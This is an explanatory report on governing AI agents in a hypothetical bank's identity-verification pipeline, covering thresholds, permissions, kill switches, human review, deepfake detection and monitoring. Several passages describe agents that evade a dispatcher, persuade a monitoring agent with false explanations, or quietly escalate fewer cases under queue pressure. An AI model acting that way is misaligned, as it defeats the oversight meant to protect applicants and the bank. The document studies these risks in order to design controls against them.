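A fixed threshold does little by itself if an agent can choose the model, because switching to a more lenient model has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The bank also has to tie each threshold to a model version, because a score of 80 from version 5 may be weaker evidence than the same score from version 4.

Thresholds on an agent's own confidence need even more care. In the AWS design, the supervisor compares confidence scores from agents that run on general-purpose AI models. If an agent reports 96% confidence in cases where it is right only 90% of the time, an unchanged 95% threshold will let the system approve all those cases automatically, and one in ten will be wrong.

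A bank could reasonably let staff tighten a threshold at once and require approval only for loosening it, but the 2011 guidance warns that the effect of conservative adjustments in complex models may not be obvious. For example, if the bank tightened the accurate model's threshold while the selector could still send refused applicants to the original, lenient fast model, many impostors would get in through the fast model.

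The permission to recommend an outcome should be separate from the permission to approve it. At the invented bank, an agent could recommend passing an applicant, but only the risk engine could open the account. Before doing so, it would check that the applicant had taken a permitted route and passed every required test. Each model would attach a digital signature to its result, so that an agent could not alter or invent results. If the agents used the same password as the risk engine, they could open accounts themselves.

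The FSB's draft controls for agents include prohibited actions, approval checkpoints and dual authorization for financial transactions, according to Certavixx Technologies' response to the FSB's consultation. JPMorganChase also lists constraining agents' activity among the practices it has identified for governing them.

The AWS design shows why permissions should differ between agents. One of its agents looks for points where applicants give up and recommends ways to keep them. It shares memory with the agents that look for fraud. A bank may well want those recommendations, but it should not let an agent with that job order a retry or choose a model.

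### Time limits and safe defaults

A time limit stops agents from passing an application back and forth indefinitely. Kubam's pipeline averaged 2.7 seconds from start to finish, so 30 seconds of computing time would leave plenty of time for legitimate reruns. The AWS design aims for less than five minutes and would need a longer limit. The time an applicant spends recording a new video should not count toward the limit, or the bank will penalize people who are slow with their phones.

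The limit can also make the routing problem worse. If the accurate model is slow on a busy evening, a selector that tries to finish within 30 seconds will favor the fast one. When time runs out, the dispatcher should therefore put the application on hold, and the bank should not count holds against the selector when measuring its performance. The recovery agent should not be allowed to use a hold to restart the application with a fresh set of attempts.

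A safe default determines what happens when a service is down. Suppose the liveness service fails for two hours and applications arrive evenly through the day. About 833 people apply during the outage, about 8 of them impostors. If the pipeline skips the liveness check, all 8 get past that step, as many as the accurate model would normally miss in 16 days, though other checks may still stop some of them. If the pipeline refuses everyone, it turns away about 825 honest people.

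Holding the applications until the service recovers is better than either. The identification rule allows a bank to verify customers after opening their accounts, so the bank could also open accounts that can't yet send money. That is more convenient for customers, but a fraudster may still be able to use an account that can only receive money.

When the service comes back, hundreds of held applications arrive along with the normal traffic. The dispatcher should release them gradually, because the selector favors the fast model when a queue builds suddenly. If the dispatcher itself fails, the models should accept no orders. This makes the dispatcher a single point of failure, which Kubam's design is meant to avoid. The bank can run a second copy, but it shouldn't let the agents continue without a dispatcher.

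### Whether one agent can police the others

Kubam assigns this job to the policy compliance agent and lists regulatory alignment and auditability as the agent's benefits, but measures neither. If the agent is a set of fixed rules, it is much the same as the dispatcher. If it is a language model, how much protection it gives depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agents it watches.

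If the recovery agent makes 1,000 improper retry requests in a month and the policy agent catches 95% of them, 50 get through. But suppose that in 600 of those requests the recovery agent wrongly attributes the low score to dim lighting. If the policy agent runs on the same language model, it may accept all 600. If it still catches 95% of the other 400, a total of 620 get through. A test that used only the other kinds of request would still show a 95% success rate.

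The bank can reduce this problem by using a different base model for the policy agent and by giving it the scores and error codes without the recovery agent's explanation. A persuasive account of bad lighting then cannot influence the policy agent. Different base models may still share some errors, since their suppliers may have trained them on similar data.

A language model is most useful for rules that are hard to write as code. It could judge whether a request for another document makes sense for a particular applicant, or whether the pipeline's message to a refused applicant is misleading. The bank should let it block or hold an action but never authorize one that the dispatcher forbids. Its mistakes would then cause delays and lose customers, but could not allow a route that the bank had prohibited.

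### Who may stop the system

In November 2026, after the OCC published its framework for examiners, a Polsinelli lawyer advised banks to document what their AI tools may do, what customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down, according to PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework suggests that a bank may document when a system needs human review or should be suspended. For more consequential or autonomous uses, the bank may also test its arrangements for containing and suspending a system and for recovering afterward.

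The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every running agent without making a phone call. That is a good test of ownership, but the accountable person may be asleep when something goes wrong. Under the 2011 approach, control staff have the authority to restrict models, but they probably work office hours. The invented bank should therefore let any engineer on duty stop the agents at night, without asking the team that needs new customers. Restarting them should require approval from control staff, because the person who fixed the fault may be too confident in the repair.

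Duffus and May write in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that a kill switch "is only as good as the planning surrounding it". Part of that planning is to provide more limited switches. Putting every new application on hold affects about 417 people an hour, so an engineer with an ambiguous warning will hesitate to do it. On weaker evidence, the engineer can replace the selector with a fixed rule, which only slows the process somewhat, or turn off retries after refusals, which affects only applicants who have already failed a check.

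The bank has to validate the fixed rule in advance, or in an emergency it will switch to a configuration that nobody has tested. It should also practice the switch during normal business, at a quiet hour. Internal auditors can test the limits by sending the dispatcher requests for forbidden routes and checking that it rejects them. If the logs show that the dispatcher has never rejected a real request, either the agents have never requested a forbidden route or some of their requests are bypassing the dispatcher.

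Stopping the agents doesn't undo what they have already done. If the selector sent dim videos to the fast model for three evenings before anyone noticed, some impostors may already have accounts, and closing those accounts won't recover any money the impostors have moved. The bank should block outgoing payments from every account opened through the faulty route, then recheck those customers' identities.

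## Escalation to human reviewers

The dispatcher can keep the hypothetical bank's agents on permitted routes, but it can't determine whether a worn license and a blurry video belong to an honest applicant. The bank sends such cases to human reviewers, who see 300 of its 10,000 applications a day. How much protection the reviewers add depends on which 300 applications they receive, what each file contains and how long they have to read it.

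### One case from trigger to decision

Suppose an applicant moved last month. Her license shows the old address, a credit bureau has the new one, and her risk score falls between the thresholds for passing and refusing. Kubam's anomaly escalation agent would probably flag this case, though the paper doesn't specify how uncertain or unusual a case must be to be flagged. When the agent flags a case, a case management service notifies an analyst.

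The hypothetical bank should put its most important escalation triggers in fixed code, including a middling score and any unresolved conflict between two sources. The agents could escalate other cases that look odd, but they could not remove any of these triggers. Otherwise, an agent that resolves the address conflict by querying another database could also decide not to report it to a reviewer.

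The AWS design sends low-confidence cases to a person with "comprehensive context", which helps the reviewer only if no important facts have been lost before the case arrives. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured how often agents lose facts when they hand over a case. They gave two language models 100 variants of KYC and money-laundering cases. Each model worked as a single agent, a chain of three agents, or a coordinator with subagents. In the last two setups, an agent saw only the written summary of another agent's work.

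A model working alone had no handovers and lost no facts. When facts had to cross two handovers, the chain of agents running on Qwen2.5-32B lost 9 of the 16 it had found, and the coordinated team lost 22 of 26. With the stronger gpt-4.1-mini, the chain lost 1 of 30 and the team lost 1 of 18. The agents failed to escalate a risky case when they lost facts pointing to a hidden owner whom the bank should have screened, and they escalated a harmless case when they lost facts showing that the customer merely shared a politician's name. Both models are weak by current standards and handled very few cases correctly from start to finish, so these loss rates probably don't apply to newer agents. But a human reviewer who reads only a summary, like the last agent in the chain, can't see facts that were dropped earlier. The reviewer should therefore see the original video and license, with every attempt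 and score in order, before reading the agents' conclusions.

### When the bank cannot verify an applicant

If a bank cannot form a reasonable belief about who an applicant is, the identification rule leaves decisions about refusals, restricted accounts, closures and suspicious activity reports to the bank's own procedures. The text on eCFR doesn't require a human reviewer for any of these decisions.

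The standard also means that a case should stay on hold if the reviewer runs out of time, because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong with a file may still lack enough evidence for a reasonable belief. The table shows the decisions a reviewer at the invented bank could make about the applicant who moved.

| Decision | Possible reason | What the bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | A recent utility bill confirms the move | How the reviewer resolved the conflict between the addresses |
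| Ask for more evidence | She can send a bill next week | The request, the method of checking and the result |
| Open a restricted account | The remaining doubt is small | The restrictions and the deadline for lifting them |
| Refuse | She cannot account for the new address | The checks tried, their results and the reason for refusal |
| Refer for a possible suspicious activity report | Her face appears on applications in three other names | The evidence and who received it |

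Besides the records the identification rule requires, the bank would be sensible to record what triggered the escalation, what the agents recommended, how long the reviewer took and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a prototype, built with a Danish fintech startup, that does part of this by logging every agent decision with a rationale. The paper cites SR 11-7 as the basis for this logging.

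### What overrides reveal

An override is a human decision to ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC treated each override as a sign that the model has some limitation or isn't performing as intended, and said banks should analyze the reasons for overrides and track how they turn out. If the override rate is high, or if overrides consistently improve results, the model often needs revision. The Federal Reserve's 2026 text has no passage on overrides and mentions only overlays, which are adjustments to a model's output, usually for a whole group of cases.

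The 2011 approach suits a loan officer who sees every application next to its credit score and can object to any of them. At the invented bank, an agent picks most of the cases that people see. Suppose the agents attach a recommendation to each of the 300 cases and reviewers reverse 30, an override rate of 10%. Then a new deepfake tool produces videos that the liveness models score as clearly genuine, and 20 more impostors a day get accounts. None of them reaches a reviewer, so the override rate stays at 10%. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes the same restriction in fraud work generally, noting that people in an alert review system judge only the cases the model flags.

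Changes in the rate can also mislead. If the escalation agent starts sending easier cases, reviewers might reverse only 6 of the 300, and the drop to 2% would make the agents seem to have improved. An agent that sends only cases it cannot decide would have about half its recommendations reversed. By the 2011 standard, a rate that high suggests that the model needs revision, even though the agent is sending people the cases where they can help most.

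Separating cases by trigger makes the override rate among cases caught by fixed triggers easier to compare from month to month, because the agents can't control which cases those are. That rate still doesn't measure errors the agents make with high confidence, which the bank can find only by also checking cases that nobody escalated.

Tracking how overrides turn out is harder still, because a bank rarely learns whether it was right to refuse someone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same problem for declined purchases. When a reviewer approves someone the agents wanted to refuse, later fraud may show who was right, but the bank gets no such evidence when the reviewer refuses someone the agents wanted to approve.

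Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves more generally that a bank cannot tell from its records how many of today's automated approvals are wrong if their true outcomes are still unknown and it assumes nothing about them. The records would look the same whether every approval was right or every one was wrong. To estimate today's error rate from past cases, the bank has to assume some limit on how much fraud has changed since then.

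### Reviewers' time

At six minutes each, 300 cases a day take 30 hours, so the bank needs five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases. If the agents escalate 6% of applications instead of 3%, it needs ten. Applications arrive every day of the week. If reviewers work five days a week, the bank must employ seven to have five at work each day, or 14 to have ten, before allowing for holidays and illness.

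If reviewers can handle 300 cases a day and escalations double to 600, a bank that doesn't add staff can let 300 cases a day pile up, halve the review time to three minutes per case, or raise the escalation threshold until only 300 cases qualify. Applicants and managers are least likely to notice the higher threshold. On a quiet day, the last case that reviewers reach may be barely suspicious. During a wave of deepfakes, 800 applications may look more suspicious than that one, and 500 of them will go through without review. If one in ten of those 500 is fraudulent, reviewers never see 50 impostors they would have seen on a quiet day. Because it has too few reviewers, the bank accepts more risk when fraudsters are most active.

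U.S. Bank used thresholds this way to monitor transactions, though not to open accounts. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software, which let it employ fewer investigators. It had 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee wrote that the number of alerts the bank reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". The bank knew that the caps excluded suspicious transactions, because investigators had also examined samples of alerts just below the cutoff. In November 2011, staff reported that, on average, half of the transactions in those samples over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank kept the caps and, five months later, stopped the sampling.

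A review that mostly covered six-month periods found that U.S. Bank had failed to report over $318 million in suspicious activity because it suppressed alerts. The authorities imposed a $185 million penalty for these and other violations, according to *U.S. Bank Assessed $185 Million Penalty for Violating Bank Secrecy Act* (2018). FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on the bank's former chief operational risk officer.

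People set those caps, and some of their colleagues objected in writing. If the invented bank's escalation agent can see how long the reviewers' queue is, it may escalate fewer cases on busy days without anyone deciding that it should. The bank should hide the queue from the agent, set the escalation threshold by the risk it is willing to accept, and hold any cases that exceed the reviewers' capacity.

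Software can save reviewers time by collecting documents and database results. AWS expects its design to let each specialist handle up to four times as many cases. If reviewers at the invented bank did that in the same working hours, they would have 90 seconds per case. That may be enough to read a summary, but it leaves no time to call the applicant.

Deng's results suggest that 3% may be too low. He simulated a policy that automates a group of decisions only when recent random checks support doing so. Even assuming that fraud patterns stay the same, people had to handle 24.1% to 46.0% of cases in three data sets. At the lower figure, the invented bank would need about 40 reviewers a day. Deng's data come from payments and cryptocurrency, so the comparison with identity verification is rough, but it does show how much human work a bank may need to justify the decisions it automates.

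*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* criticizes methods that send every case to the most accurate analyst, since that person has limited time. The invented bank's best judge of faces can handle 60 cases a day, and should get the cases that colleagues are most likely to get wrong.

### How well people spot fake faces

Reviewers may not be much better than the software at judging whether a face on a screen is real. In a test described in *DF26* (2026), an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labeled videos as real or fake. They recognized only 52.6% of the fakes in a new collection, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two related data sets. They labeled about three-quarters of the real videos correctly in all three.

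People identified fake videos more accurately in other recent experiments. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether a speaker was really the named person, a task closer to an identity check, and correctly identified 73% of the fakes. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos. They felt equally confident about both kinds of video, so a bank can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to show which decisions need a second opinion.

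Suppose 30 of the 300 escalated applicants are impostors with videos like those in *DF26*, and reviewers do as well as its volunteers. They would catch about 16 impostors and pass 14, while wrongly suspecting about 65 of the 270 honest applicants. The experiments therefore show that a second look at the video adds little. A full review would probably do better, because in practice a reviewer also has the license and the database results, and can ask the applicant for more information.

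Training helps people spot some fakes. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed 524 people still images of faces, half of them fake. Each person judged fakes from one of five generators, before and after a few minutes' training. Before training, when people judged one image at a time, average accuracy ranged from 57% for StyleGAN2, a 2020 generator, to 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024. Some newer fakes were easier to spot because they looked too polished.

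Lessons about a particular generator raised accuracy on GPT-5's faces from 82% to 94%. General lessons barely changed accuracy on GPT-5's faces and lowered it on Stable Diffusion's from 88% to 81%. This is a problem for banks, which seldom know what tool a fraudster used. However, Guo and colleagues found no significant decline in accuracy when 342 of the participants returned five months later.

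A bank could also hire reviewers who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, known as super-recognizers. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that untrained super-recognizers caught 41% of the fakes, compared with about 30% for ordinary participants. In separate groups given five minutes of training, super-recognizers caught 64% and ordinary participants 51%.

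Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3 faces. The other training experiment also included faces of this type, but untrained people did much better in it. One possible reason is that Gray and colleagues left out pictures with glasses or hats. Guo and colleagues found that mismatched glasses often give these fakes away. A bank that tells applicants to remove their glasses for the selfie would deprive its reviewers of that clue.

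Comparable recent experiments on forged licenses are hard to find. Kubam's accuracy figures for documents measure the software's performance, so they don't show how well a reviewer would do with the forgeries the software cannot classify.

### Automation bias and explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably.

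The finding about effort applies to the design of the reviewer's screen. If approving an applicant takes one click and refusing one requires a paragraph of explanation, a tired reviewer will approve more people. The bank should ask for a short reason for either decision.

Bank reviewers may be less prone to automation bias than the participants in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the other nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice carefully. When studies did find the bias among experts doing realistic work, it was much weaker.

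Expertise doesn't eliminate automation bias, however. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it in about 7% of cases among pathology specialists, although AI help improved their results overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it may have made the errors more severe. Some reviewers at the hypothetical bank would presumably also abandon a correct judgment after reading the agents' recommendation. The bank can measure how often this happens by recording each reviewer's opinion before and after showing the recommendation.

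An explanation could help a reviewer notice a bad recommendation, or it could make the recommendation more persuasive. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations led to fairer decisions in an experiment on parole. But fairer decisions are not necessarily more accurate, and the explainable AI studies in the 2025 survey found automation bias. The content of the explanation matters a great deal. An explanation such as "The first two videos failed, and the third passed a different model" gives the reviewer something to check, while "The low score is probably due to poor lighting" encourages the reviewer to agree.

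### Individual cases and the whole system

A bank can review many individual applicants without providing what SR 11-7 calls effective challenge, which is directed at the model and must be able to change it. Suppose a reviewer correctly refuses 12 impostors in a week and notices that all 12 submitted dim videos, which the selector sent to the fast model. The selector will keep sending dim videos there unless the bank changes it.

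Reviewers are well placed to notice such patterns, but they usually lack the time and authority to act on them. If the bank pays them by the number of cases they close, they also lose money when they investigate the selector. They should be able to use paid time to report a pattern to control staff, who must then test it and respond. These reports would not replace independent validation, because reviewers see only escalated cases and rely on the system being tested.

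### Safeguard or formality

The case for human review is that people can find out things the software can't. A reviewer can call an applicant, ask for another document and recognize an innocent explanation that the developers did not anticipate. Kubam acknowledges that the framework handles rare documents and extreme lighting less well, and recommends expert review of ambiguous cases. Escalation also directs reviewers to the cases where they can make the most difference, because one new piece of evidence may decide the outcome when the models' results are evenly split but would seldom change it in a clear case.

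Critics can reply that this describes an ideal reviewer. A real reviewer may have 90 seconds to decide, a summary that omits an earlier refusal, and a supervisor who wants the queue cleared. She may then approve what the agents recommend, and the bank tells examiners that a person made the decision. If the applicant turns out to be an impostor, she takes the blame, even though she had no influence over the threshold or the workload. On this view, the bank would do better to strengthen its automated checks. Axelsen and colleagues partly take this approach, designing their agents so that humans are not the main counterpart in every decision but still handle exceptions.

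More automation does not solve the problem of ambiguous cases, because a program will also make mistakes on them. It makes sense to stop paying for reviews that add nothing, but a high rate of agreement between reviewers and agents can't establish whether reviews are useful. Reviewers may agree because the agents are right or because they aren't checking the cases carefully.

The invented bank can test how often reviewers catch errors by secretly adding ten fake applications with wrong recommendations to their queue each day. These take an hour to review, at six minutes each. After 30 days the bank has 300 results, enough to estimate the share caught to within about six percentage points. It should compare the reviewers who only rewatch the video with those who also contact the applicant.

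If contacting people makes a large difference, the bank could spend 12 minutes on each review, so its 30 hours would cover 150 cases. It could ask the other 150 applicants to visit a branch or wait for more staff. Some honest applicants would give up, but the bank would no longer count a quick look at a video as a second check.

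## Monitoring after launch

Human reviewers at the hypothetical bank see 300 of the 10,000 applications it receives each day, so the bank will find mistakes in the rest only if it looks for them. Validators tested the pipeline before launch, but fraudsters' methods, applicants' phones and the pipeline itself change afterward. Banks often never learn which of their identity decisions were wrong, whereas lenders can eventually compare their forecasts with the loans that went unpaid.

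### What the agencies expected

The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC called for banks to monitor a model from its first day of real use, at a frequency that suits the risk. Monitoring should confirm that the bank has implemented the model properly, is using it as intended and is getting the performance it expected.

Monitoring includes process verification, which checks that every component works as designed. Data inputs must still be accurate and complete, only approved people may change the code, and a log must record every change. At the invented bank, an engineer could send the image-quality service the same 100 dim videos every night and check that it still grades them as dim. The engineer could also compare the dispatcher's log of approved model runs with the models' own logs. A run that appears only in a model's log means an agent bypassed the dispatcher.

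Benchmarking compares a model's inputs and outputs with those of an alternative. The agencies gave the example of pricing models, which banks can compare with more accurate ones that are too slow to run every day. The bank could do the same for the fast liveness model by rerunning the videos it checked each day through the accurate model overnight, and investigate if the two start to disagree on 6% of them instead of 3%. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because one deepfake may fool both models. The agencies warned of a "false degree of comfort" when a model and its benchmark match.

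Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis in which the bank compares a model's forecasts with actual results from a period whose data the developers did not use. The results must span the full forecast period, so a forecast of defaults within a year needs a year of results. For models with long horizons, the agencies also wanted "early warning" measures that start very soon after launch. The bank should review each model at least once a year to decide whether it works and whether the existing checks are sufficient. That review could simply affirm earlier work.

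The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC keeps outcomes analysis, monitoring for changed conditions and procedures for responding to problems. It drops process verification, early-warning measures and the annual minimum, so the frequency of monitoring now depends on the model, its materiality and the available data. A bank can set its own schedule for the liveness classifiers, which the guidance still covers, but it has to design the whole monitoring program itself for a language-model agent.

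### Why identity checks are hard to score

A fraudster who passes identity verification may behave well for a long time. According to Proof's *The Fraud Files* (2026), a synthetic identity (a fictitious person built from real and made-up details) may have a year or more of clean transactions before the fraud. For *Auto Fraud Losses Higher Among Those in Traditionally Better Risk Tiers* (2025), the credit bureau TransUnion counted fraud losses two years after lenders made the loans.

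Banks never discover some false acceptances. Criminals have opened accounts with identities that they probably made with generative AI, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds, according to Global Relay's *FinCEN alert on fraud schemes involving deepfake media*. The victims may be customers of other banks. The bank that opened the account then has no loss to trace back to a bad selfie check.

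These delays make recent results look better than they are. Suppose the invented bank wrongly accepts 90 impostors every month, and 10% of them are discovered within three months and 40% within a year. The bank will then know of 9 frauds among accounts opened three months ago and 36 among those opened a year ago. A manager comparing these numbers will conclude that the pipeline has become four times better, though nothing has changed. The bank should compare groups of accounts at the same age, such as January's and April's accounts, each three months after opening.

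Known frauds can also be a misleading measure of errors in identity checks. *The Professionalization of Fraud*, a report from the identity verification vendor Entrust, attributes 52% of fraud in banking to account takeover and 48% to new accounts. If a thief takes over an honest customer's account, the original identity check was correct. Counting that case as a false acceptance would lead the bank to retrain a liveness model that had worked correctly.

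False rejections are even harder to count, because a refused customer usually goes to another bank. The invented bank could invite a random sample of refused applicants to a video call with a trained employee. If 60 of 200 invited applicants accept and 50 prove who they are, at least a quarter of the 200 refusals were wrong. The other 140 could be fraudsters or people who have already opened an account elsewhere, so the true share may be much higher.

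Fraudsters change their methods, so a back-test that takes a year to complete measures how well the pipeline handled the previous year's methods. *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026), from the fraud-detection company SentiLink, describes identity thieves who route their traffic through home internet connections that are missing from major commercial detection lists. They also supply phone numbers and email addresses that the victim has abandoned.

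The agencies expected that some models would be hard to back-test. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a copy of the cover letter for local banks, lists possible responses, including restricting a model's use, relying on other models and applying other compensating controls. For identity checks, the most useful additional step is for the bank to audit decisions to produce its own evidence about outcomes.

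### What recent fraud figures measure

Most published fraud figures come from companies that sell fraud detection, and they generally omit undetected fraud. In Entrust's data for September 2025 to August 2026, document fraud fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, the lowest rate in the report's eight-year history, but the share of forgeries that Entrust grades as medium in sophistication rose from about 2% to 39%. If the fraud rate is a share of all document checks, medium forgeries rose from about 6 to 98 per 10,000 checks while the total fell from 310 to 250. The one-year jump in medium forgeries could partly reflect a change in how Entrust grades them. The fall in the total could mean that there was less fraud or that more forgeries went undetected.

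Entrust's deepfake detections rose 165%. Injection attacks, in which a fraudster feeds video directly into the verification process, bypassing the camera, grew 224% in volume but only 40% as a rate. The gap suggests Entrust handled more than twice as many checks as the year before, in which case much of the rise in deepfake detections may come from the extra checks. Entrust also reports that much of the injected material is genuine video or photographs of real people. A stolen genuine video contains no deepfake to detect, so a bank should monitor where each video came from as well as how it looks.

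SentiLink analyzed more than 170 million account applications and found that the synthetic fraud rate fell in the first half of 2026 but stayed within its usual range of 0.5 to 0.9% of applications. Mobile ID World's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Now 11 Percent of All Global Fraud* reports an eightfold increase on 2024, based on LexisNexis data on 116 billion transactions. Synthetic identities ranked third in that data, behind first-party fraud at 38%, according to Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8x in 2025*. SentiLink's range is the better guide for account opening because it is a share of applications, while the 11% is a share of fraud. At 10,000 applications a day, SentiLink's range would mean 50 to 90 synthetic identities, not counting ordinary identity theft.

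Dollar figures need the same care. Mitek and Datos Insights put US unsecured credit losses at $2.94 billion in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) gives more than $3.3 billion for the year ending 2024, but that figure is lenders' exposure, meaning money at risk. TransUnion cautions in its *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) that its estimates cover only the credit categories it measured. A checking account opened to launder money probably appears in neither total.

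### Random audits

In a random audit, people thoroughly recheck a random sample of the decisions that nobody reviewed. Suppose 0.5% of the 9,700 automated decisions the invented bank makes each day are wrong acceptances. The bank would then be accepting 48 or 49 of the 100 fraudulent applications it receives each day, so the pipeline is failing badly. A daily sample of 200 would have a 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, chance of containing at least one wrong acceptance, so the auditors would find nothing on more than one day in three.

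Several days of samples give a much clearer picture. The last column uses the Rule of 3 from biometric testing.

| Days | Decisions audited | Chance of at least one wrong acceptance | Expected number | If auditors find none, the rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 63% | 1 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 600 | 95% | 3 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 5 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 6,000 | Over 99.9% | 30 | 0.05% |

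If a month of audits found 30 errors, the bank could place the true error rate between roughly 0.35% and 0.65%. If the auditors found none, the bank could be fairly confident that it wrongly accepts fewer than five people a day. Random audits are much less useful for detecting small changes. If the bank wrongly accepts three impostors a day, a day's sample has only a 6% chance of including one, and a month of audits would find about two.

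The pattern of errors matters as well as the number. In 2011, the agencies advised banks to check whether a trading model's errors cluster. Five wrong acceptances spread over a week suggest a general weakness, while five in one busy evening suggest a problem with the model selector.

These figures assume that auditors recognize every impostor they see. If they recognize half, the chance of finding one in a day's sample drops from 63% to 39%. Banks often detect AI-made identity documents when they re-review a customer's account-opening file, according to a FinCEN analysis reported in ABA Banking Journal (2024). But a fraudster with a synthetic identity may have recorded a genuine video of his own face, so auditors could find nothing wrong with it. They should also confirm the license with the state that issued it, call the customer, and search for the same face or device in other applications.

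At 12 minutes each, 200 audits a day take 40 hours, more than the 30 hours the bank spends on escalated cases. Auditing 50 a day would take 10 hours, but the bank would need four times as long to collect the same amount of evidence. Whatever the sample size, fixed code should draw the sample after the decision, so that the agents can't treat the sampled cases differently.

### Weighting the sample by risk

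The bank can find more errors with the same 200 audits by focusing on risky cases. Suppose a tenth of the automated decisions, 970 a day, involve a retry after a refusal or a score just above the threshold, and this group contains 80% of the wrong acceptances. About 4% of the decisions in this group would then be wrong, compared with 0.11% of the rest. If auditors check 150 cases from the risky group and 50 from the rest, they should find about six errors a day instead of one, and their chance of finding at least one rises to 99.8%.

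The audit deliberately samples the risky group more heavily, so the six errors don't mean that 3% of all automated decisions are wrong. Each audited case in the risky group represents about 6.5 decisions, and each one in the other group represents about 175. Six errors in the risky group and none in the other therefore give an estimate of 39 wrong acceptances a day. One error in the other group would add 175 to that estimate, so the bank should pool several weeks of results before it relies on the total.

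Cases that look safe still need random audits, because the liveness models could score a new kind of deepfake as clearly genuine. If all 48 or 49 daily errors were among these cases, 50 audits of them would have a 24% chance of finding at least one on a given day, compared with 63% for a purely random sample of 200. Risk weighting works best against fraud that the bank already knows how to recognize, so the random part of the sample has to catch the rest.

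### Measures specific to agents

Audits take days to reveal a problem. For earlier warning, the bank can also track the agents' behavior, which it can measure within minutes. The normal values below are invented and assume the bank allows three independent attempts at the liveness check.

| Measure | Normal value | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness attempts per case | 1.07 | Worse pictures, or an agent that treats refusals as breakdowns |
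| Share of cases on each route | 10% use the fast model | A long queue, a change in image grading, or fraudsters repeating what worked |
| Pass rate on attempts 1, 2 and 3 | 94%, 79% and 20% | Fraudsters learning from refusals |
| Escalation rate | 3% | Different applicants, or an agent that has become more or less cautious |
| Tool errors | 1% of calls | An outage, or fraudsters causing failures to get free reruns |
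| Stored test cases with known answers | Same results as last week | A changed model, prompt or tool |

The pass rate by attempt number deserves particular attention because it can reveal that fraudsters are learning from refusals. With the error rates from the validation example (1% of impostors pass and 5% of genuine applicants fail), most genuine applicants pass within two attempts. About 123 applicants reach the third attempt, and 98 of them are fraudsters. If the fraudsters learn enough from two refusals to pass 25% of the time on their third attempt, the pass rate on that attempt rises from 20% to 39%. The overall pass rate rises only from 99.0% to 99.3%, which few people would notice on a dashboard.

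The bank should count not only attempts within each application but also how often the same face, device or taxpayer number reappears in a new one. Smile ID, another verification company, found that attempts reusing stolen or fraudulent identity data more than doubled in a year, according to IT-Online.

Suppose fraudsters learn to reach the fast model, and its daily load grows from 1,000 cases to only 1,050. A cap on the model's traffic would miss this shift, but route shares can reveal it. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 30, so a single day at 1,050 looks unremarkable. Over five days, the bank would see 5,250 cases instead of 5,000, while chance would typically move the total by about 67. The increase is then hard to dismiss as chance, although real traffic also varies with weekdays and holidays. The bank could then check which routes the impostors in its audits had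 taken.

The bank could run a stored set of 200 past applications through the pipeline every night as test cases. Any change in a liveness classifier's scores is a reason to investigate. For language-model agents, the bank has to compare proportions over many runs, as in validation. These tests are good at detecting changes inside the pipeline, including a supplier's unannounced update, but they can't detect a new kind of fraud because the stored cases stay the same. The bank should therefore add newly confirmed frauds every month and keep the old cases for comparison.

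### Alarm thresholds

Under the 2011 guidance, banks compare outcomes with expected ranges and set thresholds for acceptable error in advance. They can also set thresholds for an agent's behavior, such as its escalation rate. At a rate of 3%, the invented bank expects 300 escalations a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of normal random variation) of about 17. An alarm set at two standard deviations goes off below 266 or above 334, and one set at three goes off below 249 or above 351.

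The wider limits cause far fewer false alarms, but the bank detects problems later. Suppose the bank tracks 20 independent measures, each roughly normally distributed.

| Alarm limit | False alarms a month | Average wait to notice escalations falling to 270 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 27 | 2.5 days |
| Three standard deviations | 1.6 | 10 days |

If each false alarm takes an engineer two hours, the narrower limits take up about 55 hours of engineers' time a month. The bigger problem is probably that engineers will investigate alarms less carefully after so many false ones. One compromise is to act only when a measure crosses the narrower limit in the same direction two days in a row, which cuts false alarms to less than one a month.

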